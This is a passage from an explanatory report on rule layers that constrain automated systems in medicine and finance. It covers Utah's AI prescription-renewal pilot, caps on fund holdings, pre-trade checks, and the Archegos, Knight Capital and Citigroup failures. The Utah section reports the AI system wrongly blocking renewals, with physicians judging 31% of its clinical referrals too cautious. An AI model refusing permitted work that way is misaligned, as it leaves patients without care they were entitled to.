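Most of the remaining safety failures were errors in detecting the molecular findings, before any rule applied. A fixed rule makes such errors more serious. If the system wrongly reports a POLE mutation, the rule moves a patient with an aggressive tumour to the low-risk group, whatever the tissue looks like, and the patient may not receive needed treatment.

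### Utah's prescription-renewal pilot

A rule can also bar a model from handling some cases. Utah used this approach in 2026, when it let the company Doctronic renew prescriptions with an AI system. Patients confirm that they are in the state, and the system reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions. If the renewal seems appropriate, it goes to a pharmacy. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price as $4 per renewal.

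The limits on scope are simple enough for anyone to check:

- The drug must be on a list of about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions.
- A licensed professional must already have prescribed it.
- The renewal may last 30, 60 or 90 days and may not change the treatment.
- Controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring are excluded.

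Uncertain cases go to a physician. The plan was to reduce human review in stages. In the first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, the company will check a 10% sample, and in the third, cases chosen at random. Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Becker's Hospital Review says it ends after review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, says it ends after the first 250 patients.

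Neither reviewing 250 renewals nor sampling 10% of them would establish that serious errors are rare. If physicians reviewed 250 renewals and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. If 10 of 10,000 renewals were harmful, a random 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of including none of them.

### What the pilot found

In May, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information about a case, a second one reviewed it. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

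The 97% is weaker evidence than it appears. A second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals at random, 99% would get at least one approval.

The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the referrals made for clinical reasons and considered the other 31% too cautious. If that share holds for all the referrals, about 9 of every 100 requests were false blocks. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would reduce false blocks, but the published figures don't show how many harmful renewals it would let through.

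The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who judged a small sample of cases on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the system and the physician would both approve the renewal, and their decisions would count as agreement. Utah has since begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, but the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

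### The medical board's objection

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned about only after the system was running. The board mainly argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone should consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or new interactions have appeared and whether the drug still works. Without this review, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This was true of Phase 1 but did not answer the objection to the later phases.

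A list of eligible drugs cannot show whether a drug that was safe for a patient last year is still safe now. The system checks a record of which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published in May, notes that such a record may omit blood tests, blood pressure, a recent pregnancy or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. The record may also list a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped the drug.

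The office nevertheless decided against requiring access to patients' full medical records. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval, and many online clinics renew prescriptions without earlier records. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider, so such a requirement could exclude some of the people the pilot might help most. The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and noting the reason if they refuse.

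The memorandum acknowledges a weakness in its comparison with existing practice. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, but the AI system has only a text conversation. Past measurements also matter most in long-term illness.

The memorandum also argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which full records would matter most. Yet it goes on to propose new rules for several drugs that were still on the list:

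| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for an irregular heartbeat | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, new painkillers and planned procedures, and refer any "yes" to a physician; also require current laboratory results and regular visits |
| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
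| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

Two of these rows require laboratory results, although the original exclusions were supposed to cover drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Either someone applied that exclusion too loosely or the experts disagreed about what counts as routine. The screening questions help only if patients recognise the symptoms and report them.

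By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list but kept the programme, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Utah had also approved a pilot in which software from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's software can only continue a treatment that a professional chose, so Nolla's has more freedom, but it can prescribe only eight creams and gels. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a mistake usually does little harm. Physicians review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then review at least 10% each month.

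### How the FDA treats such software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates automated insulin controllers as medical devices. It has less authority over software that advises health professionals. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can review the reasons for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so the exemption would not cover EndoGov.

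In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA also relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. It said it did not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A system that renews prescriptions without a physician does not fit this exemption, because no professional reviews the basis for its decisions. In January the FDA declined to comment on Utah's pilot and said the matter was outside its purview, Becker's Hospital Review reported. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA had signalled by July that it did not plan to intervene, although state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah can waive only its own requirements, so the pilot's later phases, in which most renewals would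 reach the pharmacy without a physician's review, depend on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

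## Finance: caps on a single holding

A cap on a single holding limits how much a fund can lose when one company fails. If no stock exceeds 10% of the fund, one bankruptcy loses the fund at most about 10%. The cap resembles a limit on a drug dose, except that a portfolio has to add up to 100%, so money that a rule layer takes out of one holding has to go elsewhere in the portfolio.

A portfolio is a list of weights, where wᵢ is the share of the fund's money in asset i. With a cap of c, the allowed set contains every list that satisfies

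w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1, and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ c for every i

The lower limit of zero rules out short selling, in which a fund borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.

### Correcting a portfolio that breaks the cap

Suppose the cap is 30% and a model proposes weights of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for assets A to D. Clipping reduces A to 30%, which leaves a tenth of the money uninvested. If the fund may hold cash, the layer can stop there. If it has to be fully invested, the obvious next step is to divide every weight by the new total, 0.9, but this pushes both A and B over the cap:

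| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed output | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Clip and rescale once | 33.3% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Clip and rescale repeatedly | 30% | 30% | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Projection | 30% | 30% | 25% | 15% |

Projection, which finds the closest allowed portfolio, adds the same amount t to every weight and then clips:

zᵢ = min(c, max(0, yᵢ + t))

C and D have to rise by the same amount because the distance depends on the squares of the changes. If C rose by 7 points and D by 3, moving a little money from C to D would bring the portfolio closer to the proposal.

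The layer only has to find the t that makes the weights add up to 100%. The total never falls as t rises, so a simple search works:

1. Find one value of t that gives too low a total and one that gives too high a total. Here t = 0 gives 90% and t = 10 gives 30 + 30 + 30 + 20 = 110%.
2. Try the value halfway between them. Here t = 5 gives 30 + 30 + 25 + 15 = 100%, which is the answer.
3. If the total is still wrong, replace one of the two starting values with the midpoint and repeat.

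Each round halves the range, so 30 rounds shrink it about a billionfold, even for a fund with thousands of stocks.

Repeated rescaling is sometimes better than projection. It keeps the model's proposed 2:1 ratio of C to D, whereas projection changes it. Projection can also put money into assets to which the model gave zero weight. A fifth asset with zero weight, for example, would receive 3.3% of the fund. A designer can prevent this by projecting only over the assets with a proposed weight above zero.

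A fully invested fund with three assets and a 30% cap has no allowed portfolio, because the weights can add up to only 90%. In general, the number of assets n times the cap c must be at least 1. If n × c is exactly 1, as with ten stocks and a 10% cap, the only allowed portfolio is 10% in each. The layer would then turn every proposal from the model into that portfolio.

### Legal caps in Europe and the United States

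Legal caps are less flexible and more complicated than a firm's own. Most funds sold to the European public are UCITS, a category created by EU law. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, lists the exact limits in *Article 52*. A fund may put at most 5% of its assets into securities from one issuer. National governments may raise this limit to 10%, but holdings that each exceed 5% may then total at most 40% of the fund. Investors call this the 5/10/40 rule.

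A fund that holds only shares therefore needs shares in at least 16 companies, for example four at 10% and twelve at 5%. Ten holdings of 10% each would satisfy a firm's own 10% cap but break the EU rule, because the holdings above 5% would total 100%.

The article also sets other limits. For instance, governments may allow a fund to put up to 35% of its assets into one state's bonds. A fund may put no more than 20% in total into a company's securities, deposits with that company and certain derivative contracts with it.

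All these limits apply to issuers, so the rule layer needs a record of who issued each security. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two listed classes of shares. A fund with 6% in one class and 5% in the other has 11% in Alphabet, but a check that treated each stock-market symbol separately would pass both holdings. Drug checks fail in the same way when they treat Coumadin and warfarin as different medicines. Article 52 also counts all the companies in a corporate group as one issuer, although governments may allow up to 20% in a group.

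The US test for a "diversified" fund, in the U.S. Code, applies to only part of the portfolio. At least 75% of the fund's assets must consist of cash, government securities, shares in other funds and holdings that each satisfy two limits:

- the holding is at most 5% of the fund's assets;
- the fund owns at most 10% of the company's voting shares.

The second limit mostly affects large funds that buy shares in small companies. A $100 billion fund that put 1% of its money into an $8 billion company would own an eighth of it.

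Neither limit applies to the remaining 25% of the fund. A fund with 25% in one stock and 5% in each of fifteen others counts as diversified in the United States, even though its largest holding is two and a half times the European maximum. An American fund can also choose to be non-diversified, so the test only determines how a fund is classified.

The US tax code's 50/5/10 rule matters more in practice than the diversification test. It is similar but applies to 50% of a fund's assets instead of 75%. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, explains that nearly all American mutual funds comply because a fund that fails the rule has to pay corporate-level tax.

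### Why the 40% limit is harder to enforce than a plain cap

A plain cap gives a convex allowed set, so projection has a single answer. The 5/10/40 rule gives a non-convex set, because a holding's whole weight counts towards the 40% limit once it passes 5%. If a UCITS fund's holdings above 5% are 10%, 9%, 7%, 6%, 5.5% and 5.5%, they total 43%, 3 points over the 40% limit.

Trimming the largest holding would mean selling 3% of the fund. The layer could instead sell only 0.5% by reducing one of the 5.5% holdings to exactly 5%. That holding would no longer count toward the total, which would drop to 37.5%. Either of the 5.5% holdings would do, so two answers are equally close and the layer needs another way to choose.

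The smallest correction is also fragile. If the trimmed stock rises slightly the next morning, it will be back above 5% and the total will be back above 42%. The layer should leave a margin by trimming the holding to, say, 4.5%.

### When prices break the cap

In driving and medicine, a rule layer mostly has to check what the model proposes. A portfolio can break a cap when nobody has proposed anything, because prices change the weights. If a stock with weight w rises by a fraction r while the rest of the fund stays flat, its new weight is

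w(1 + r)/(1 + wr)

A 9% holding passes a 10% cap after a rise of about 12%, and an 8% holding passes it after a rise of about 28%. A 4% holding that triples reaches 11%.

Shares in Nvidia, which designs the chips used in most AI systems, more than tripled in price during 2023. Caldwell (2023) reports in *How fund rules can make some pros forced sellers when a stock soars* that the Blue Whale Growth fund twice had to sell some of its Nvidia shares that year to keep the holding below 10% of the fund. Its manager, Stephen Yiu, was still optimistic about Nvidia and complained that there were no similar companies to buy instead.

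A layer for such a fund has to recalculate the weights whenever prices change and, if a holding exceeds the cap, either create a sell order or alert a person. Checking the model's orders is not enough, because a model can go a month without placing any.

The American diversification test avoids this problem. Under the U.S. Code, a fund that qualified as diversified doesn't lose that status because of later price movements, only if a purchase causes or adds to the breach. A fund can therefore keep a holding that has grown too large, but may not be able to buy more of it. For this test, checking each purchase is enough, and making no trade is a safe fallback.

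### How a cap corrects bad estimates of risk

A cap limits the damage from one bankruptcy, and it can also reduce the harm from a model's mistakes about risk. Investors usually measure risk by volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. To find the portfolio with the lowest volatility, an optimiser needs the variance of each stock (its volatility squared) and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two stocks' returns move together. For 500 stocks, that is 500 variances and 124,750 covariances, all estimated from past prices.

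Many of these estimates will be wrong, and the optimiser makes the errors worse. It puts the most money into the stocks that look safest, which tend to be those whose risk the data happen to understate.

Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, explained why limits on the weights help even when the limits themselves are wrong. They proved that the lowest-risk portfolio under such limits is the one an optimiser without limits would choose using adjusted risk estimates. For each stock held down by a cap, the adjustment adds 2δ to its variance and δ to its covariance with every other stock, where δ is larger the more strongly the cap restricts that stock.

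Suppose an optimiser divides a fund between two uncorrelated assets. It estimates a volatility of 10% for A and 30% for B, so the variances are 0.01 and 0.09. Without a cap, the lowest-risk portfolio is 90% A and 10% B. With a 60% cap, it is 60% A and 40% B, and the adjustment works out as follows:

- each asset's weight times its variance is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for A and 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036 for B;
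- without a cap, these two numbers would be equal, so δ is the gap between them, 0.03;
- A's adjusted variance is 0.01 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.07, and its covariance with B is 0.03 instead of zero.

An optimiser that received these adjusted numbers, and no cap, would choose 60% A and 40% B. In effect, the cap treats A as if its volatility were about 26%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how risky A really is:

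| True volatility of A | Portfolio volatility without the cap | Portfolio volatility with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.2% | 17.0% |
| 10% (the estimate was right) | 9.5% | 13.4% |

The cap on asset A lowers the portfolio's risk slightly if the data made A look half as risky as it is, but raises it considerably if the estimate was right. Caps are therefore most useful when the data are noisy or cover a short period, and a firm that improves its risk estimates has a reason to loosen its caps.

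In Jagannathan and Ma's tests, a ban on short selling let simple estimates from past prices perform almost as well as much more sophisticated ones. This is good evidence for limits on weights in general. Upper caps share the same mathematics, but the evidence for them is less direct because the result came from the short-selling ban. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang later corrected an error in the proof of the original paper's second proposition, in *A Note on “Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios”*; the result about upper caps is the first proposition.

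The theorem applies regardless of where the risk estimates come from, so it covers a neural network that predicts covariances and passes them to an optimiser. It doesn't cover a language model that only names stocks to buy, because it produces no risk estimates to adjust. Such a model can be overconfident about one company, and a cap still limits the loss if that company fails.

### What caps cost when a few companies dominate

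Caps do little harm when no company is very large, but between 2015 and 2024 the ten largest American stocks grew from 13% of the market's value to 31%. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, came to make up more than half of the Russell 1000 Growth Index, which many funds use as their benchmark.

These figures come from Pastor, Sikorskaya and Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Stock Market Concentration*, who studied the effects of the 50/5/10 tax rule on 4,745 US share funds from 2019 to 2024. For each fund they calculated a buffer:

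buffer = 50% − total weight of the fund's large holdings

A fund counted as constrained if its buffer was between 0 and 5%. In 2019 almost no money was in constrained funds. By the third quarter of 2024 there were 171 of them, holding nearly $1.4 trillion, or 8% of the total. They included about a third of the funds that specialise in large, fast-growing companies. The rule, which Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of the Magnificent Seven* dates to 1936, had not changed.

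As funds approached the limit, they sold some of their largest holdings, bought smaller companies and kept more cash. They sold a large holding most readily when it was volatile and close to 5% of the fund, as one would expect when a holding counts in full once it passes 5%. If a fund's large holdings total 47% and another stock drifts from 4.9% to 5.1%, the total jumps to about 52%.

The constrained growth funds then performed worse, by 0.57% over the next three months after adjusting for risk, according to Pastor and colleagues. *Regulatory Limits on the Concentration of Mutual Fund Portfolios* (2026), a summary of the same paper by the American economics research organisation NBER, gives 0.28%, as does the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. A saver with $10,000 in the fund would be $57 or $28 worse off. Both summaries put the shortfall above 1% for 2023 and 2024, when the limit affected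 the most funds.

In 2023 and 2024, stocks held as large positions by funds near or over the limit beat other stocks by 2.3% over six months, after adjusting for risk. Pastor and colleagues suggest that the rule had made these stocks too cheap by preventing optimistic managers from buying more. However, the period is short, and a trading strategy based on the effect earned returns that were only marginally significant.

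Shares in the largest technology companies mostly kept rising from 2019 to 2024, so any rule that made funds sell them was likely to look expensive over that period. In the investment newsletter *Stock market concentration and fund portfolios*, Klement accepts that the rules force some funds to sell and thinks this is good. Klement began working in finance in the late 1990s and recalls that most fund managers stayed enthusiastic about technology shares until long after the bubble had burst. Without limits, they would have bought more and lost more of their clients' money.

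A cap pays off only when a large holding collapses, which is rare, but it can lower returns in any good quarter. Six years of mostly rising prices are not enough evidence to judge whether it is worth having. Pastor and colleagues recommend reassessing the cap because the benchmarks themselves have become so concentrated, but they do not argue for abolishing diversification rules.

### Funds that cannot match their index

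A cap can also force a fund to bet against a company, even if the manager has no opinion about the stock. Suppose a stock makes up 12% of an index and a fund may hold at most 10%. If the stock rises by 50% and everything else stays flat, the index gains 6% and the fund 5%. If the stock halves instead, the fund loses less than the index.

EU law treats funds that copy an index more leniently. Governments may let them hold up to 20% of their assets in one issuer, or 35% in a single issuer in exceptional market conditions. An index fund can therefore hold the stock at 12% while an actively managed fund cannot. *Regulation should not penalise share performance of successful companies*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, proposes more consistent limits so that active funds don't have to sell shares merely because they have risen.

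In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the 20% limit to funds managed by reference to a recognised index without copying it. In July 2026 the proposal was still at the draft report stage in the European Parliament (2026). The law firm Simmons & Simmons did not expect any change to take effect before the third quarter of 2028 (*European Commission proposes further changes to UCITS Directive*, 2026).

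In 2023 a special rebalancing of the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, reduced the weights of its largest members to keep within the concentration limits. Some American index funds have instead kept following their index and told investors that they may no longer count as diversified, according to *Is a Total Stock Market Fund No Longer Diversified*, a post on the personal-finance blog White Coat Investor. The post appears to treat three holdings above 4% as a breach, but under the law only holdings above 5% count, and together these may make up as much as a quarter of the fund.

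Some researchers doubt that a concentrated market is more dangerous at all. Quantpedia's *The Fallacy of Concentration Risk* quotes a study of data since 1926 which concludes that the US market has not become riskier as it has become more concentrated. PWL Capital (2026), describing what appears to be the same research, reports that concentration did not predict returns either. It also gives the S&P 500's effective number of stocks, which is normally calculated as

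1/(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

The index's effective number of holdings is 45, meaning it is about as spread out as a portfolio of 45 equal holdings. This is close to the lowest ever but similar to the levels of 1926, 1957 and 1981, which weakens the case for making funds hold less of a company than the index does. It does not justify letting a model put 30% of a fund into one stock, since such a fund has an effective number of at most 11.

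### Measuring the cost of a cap on a model

The funds in these studies had human managers or followed an index, but learned models also run portfolios. Atradebot, an open-source project in the survey by Arshid and colleagues, automates decisions to buy and sell shares and gives portfolio advice.

The effect of capping a holding is easier to measure than the effect of blocking a prescription. A doctor never finds out what would have happened if the patient had taken the blocked drug, but share prices are public whether or not the fund bought the shares. The layer can record the proposed weights y and the executed weights z every day, and the developer can later calculate what each would have earned. The comparison is fair only if the fund is small enough that its orders would not have moved the prices.

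The returns on recorded proposals are also misleading if the model was trained with the cap in place. Because of the action aliasing described earlier, training under a 10% cap may not distinguish a proposal of 12% from one of 60%. The return on a recorded proposal of 60% is therefore weak evidence of what a model trained without the cap would have done.

### Ten holdings that behave like one

A cap applies to each holding separately and ignores how the holdings move together. For n equal holdings that each have volatility σ, and where every pair has the correlation ρ, the volatility of the portfolio is

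σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

A correlation of 0 means that the stocks move independently, and 1 means that they move in step. Ten holdings of 10%, each with a volatility of 40%, give these results:

| Correlation between each pair | Portfolio volatility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.6% |
| 0.3 | 24.3% |
| 0.6 | 32.0% |
| 0.9 | 38.2% |

All four portfolios satisfy a 10% cap, but the last is three times as volatile as the first and almost as volatile as a single stock. A tighter cap would barely help the last portfolio, because with a correlation of 0.9 its volatility stays above 37.9% however many stocks the fund buys. The 5/10/40 rule makes almost no difference either, since four holdings of 10% and twelve of 5% would have a volatility of 38.1%.

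Caps on a single holding can encourage managers to buy similar companies. A reader of Klement's post pointed out that a manager who can't buy more Apple shares will probably buy the next most similar company. The fund then looks more diversified, but its holdings all depend on the same optimism about AI and would fall together. Projection doesn't prevent this, because it spreads the excess over the other holdings without considering what they are.

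One remedy is to cap the total held in each industry, like the 30% limit on technology shares described earlier. This works only if the categories match the real risk. A chip designer, a power company and a builder of data centres may belong to three different industries but all depend on AI spending.

Another remedy is to limit the volatility of the whole portfolio, estimated from the covariances of its holdings' returns. This catches any group of stocks that moved together in the past, whatever their industry. But it brings back the estimation errors that make caps useful, and correlations often rise in a crash, when the fund most needs its holdings to move differently. A fund can reasonably use all three limits, since the plain cap is crude but doesn't depend on an estimate of risk.

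### Archegos: a concentration that no single bank could see

A cap also fails if the checking layer doesn't count everything the fund is exposed to. Archegos Capital Management, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, collapsed in March 2021 after making very large bets on a few companies, including the broadcaster ViacomCBS. It managed Hwang's own money, not the public's, so the legal caps on funds did not apply to it. People made the decisions, but a model with the same freedom could build up the same positions.

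Archegos held much of its exposure through total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank pays the client any gain on a share, and the client pays the bank any loss plus a fee. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself. The client gains or loses as if it owned the shares, but they don't appear among its holdings. The swaps also give the client no votes, so a limit based on voting shares would not count them.

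Archegos also spread its swaps across several banks. Imagine a client with $1 billion of its own money that takes out a $500 million swap on the same company with each of six banks:

| Who measures | What they count | Exposure to the company |
|---|---|---|
| A check on shares owned | Shares only | 0% of the client's money |
| Each bank | Its own swap | 50% |
| A check on all positions | Shares and all six swaps | 300% |

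If the share price falls by a third, the client has lost everything. Each bank then tries to sell its shares before the others do, which pushes the price down further.

ViacomCBS shares fell sharply in late March after the company announced a sale of new stock, and Archegos could not pay what it owed. The banks lost more than $10 billion in total, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. In 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation, in a case that included lies to the banks about what Archegos held.

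A rule layer inside the investment firm should add up the firm's shares and swaps by company, across all banks, before it applies the cap. EU law similarly requires UCITS funds to count the shares underlying most of their derivatives towards the issuer limits. A bank can't do the same for a client, because the client's contracts with other banks are confidential and the client may lie about them.

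Credit Suisse had limits on its exposure to Archegos. Archegos exceeded them for months before the collapse, and the bank's managers let it continue.

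## Finance: checks on orders before they reach the market

A firm that stays within its caps can still lose money through a mistake in an order, such as a quantity with three extra zeros. Brokers and trading firms therefore run every order through pre-trade checks just before sending it to an exchange. These checks are an output rule layer, although most of the evidence about them comes from orders placed by people or conventional software.

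### One order through the checks

Suppose a trading model outputs an order to buy 30,000 shares of a company at no more than €50.50 each. The shares trade at €50. The firm already holds 100,000 of them and has open orders, which nobody has yet filled, for another 40,000. With illustrative limits, the checks work like this:

| Check | Limit | Data needed besides the order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
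| Price band | Within 5% of the market price | A current market price | Pass (1% above) |
| Maximum size | 50,000 shares | None | Pass |
| Maximum value | €2 million | None | Pass (€1.5 million) |
| Duplicates | No identical order in the past second | Recent orders | Pass |
| Message rate | 100 messages per second | A count of recent messages | Pass (12) |
| Credit | €10 million committed in total | All holdings and open orders | Pass (€8.5 million) |
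| Position | 150,000 shares of one company | Holdings and open orders in that company | Fail (170,000) |

The layer rejects the order. If it had counted only the shares the firm already holds, the total would have been 130,000 and the order would have passed. The layer could instead cut the order to 10,000 shares, but firms usually reject the whole order because, as with openpilot's firmware, an output outside the limits may come from faulty software.

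After orders pass the pre-trade checks, a kill switch can still cancel all of a firm's unfilled orders at once, but it can't reverse completed trades. To cancel only the orders from one faulty model, the firm must have recorded which model sent each order.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), known as Rule 15c3-5 or the market access rule, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The EU's standard for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Their main requirements are:

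| | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size | Reject orders outside appropriate limits | Price bands and maximum values and sizes for every instrument |
| Repetition | Reject apparent duplicates | Limit messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeats until a designated person restarts it |
| Credit and capital | Reject orders that would exceed preset totals for a customer or the broker | Set market and credit limits that reflect the firm's capital and strategy |
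| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Required |
| Annual review | The chief executive certifies the controls | Senior management approves a report, and the firm tests its systems at twice their recent peak load |

Neither law sets numerical limits, so firms choose their own. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, found that some brokers had unreasonable capital and credit thresholds.

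Both laws specify who controls the limits. A US broker must keep its financial checks under its "direct and exclusive control", even when a customer's software generates the orders. RTS 6 likewise allows only the firm providing market access to set its clients' limits. A client that could raise its own limit would have a strong incentive to do so when the limit was about to block its orders.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) recommends that traders, risk managers and compliance staff set a firm's limits together. Traders should not be able to override hard limits, but the firm can make exceptions. Under RTS 6, an exception must be temporary, apply to a specific trade and be made only in exceptional circumstances. Risk managers must check it, and a designated person must approve it.

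Exchanges must also run their own checks on price, value and size, under *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* in the Handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), all ten trading firms examined had adequate pre-trade checks, but some had not clearly established who was responsible for them.

### How regulators apply the rules to AI

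RTS 6 covers orders from AI systems like any others, though it doesn't specifically address AI. ESMA describes firms that use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human involved. It advises these firms to consider the risks of such signals when setting their limits. It also lists retraining a model among the changes that should prompt new tests, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change.

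ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A rule layer helps little with this, because its log records which limit an order broke but not why the model generated the order.

According to ESMA, AI-based algorithmic trading is currently outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, although the EU reviews the list each year.

In the United States, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a new section on generative AI. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes FINRA's position as technologically neutral, meaning that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley, adds that autonomous agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems. It also reports that FINRA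 considers continuing human monitoring of model outputs essential.

Human monitoring is a weak safeguard against fast errors, as two expensive failures illustrate. Conventional software caused the first and a trader's typing mistake caused the second; neither involved a machine-learning model.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the fault developed over nine years:

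1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the code that counted how many shares of each parent order it had already traded. Power Peg needed this count to know when to stop, but nobody retested it.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

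On the morning of 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders after the parent orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and it lost more than $460 million on them. The trades totaled 397 million shares but averaged about 100 shares each, so an ordinary limit on order size would have let almost all of them through.

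Most of Knight's checks came before the router. They examined the parent orders, which were correct, and the fault arose afterwards. A 9.5% price limit covered child orders, but not those from parent orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. These 212 parent orders were of that kind.

The unwanted trades accumulated in an internal account called the 33 Account. It had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any software that could stop orders. Staff had to notice problems themselves, using a monitoring tool that didn't display the limits or raise alerts and that fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from, because the account held several kinds of trade.

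Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the orders in about a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped them within a minute, and Knight would have lost about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

Knight's staff also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. They tried to repair the router while it was trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

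### Citigroup, 2022

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit of the index was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. This is what happened to it:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
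|---|---|---|
| Basket entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the orders about 14 minutes later. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, fined it another £33.9 million.

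The order triggered 711 warnings in a single window that displayed 18 at a time. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) states that 65 of these came from hard limits, which leaves 646 from soft ones. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down. A final window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The hard limits stopped 56% of the basket by value, and the soft limits stopped nothing. Yet the soft limits were much better at detecting the mistake:

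| What the limit applied to | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one stock order | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | None |
| Order size relative to the stock's average daily trading | 30% | None for this type of order |

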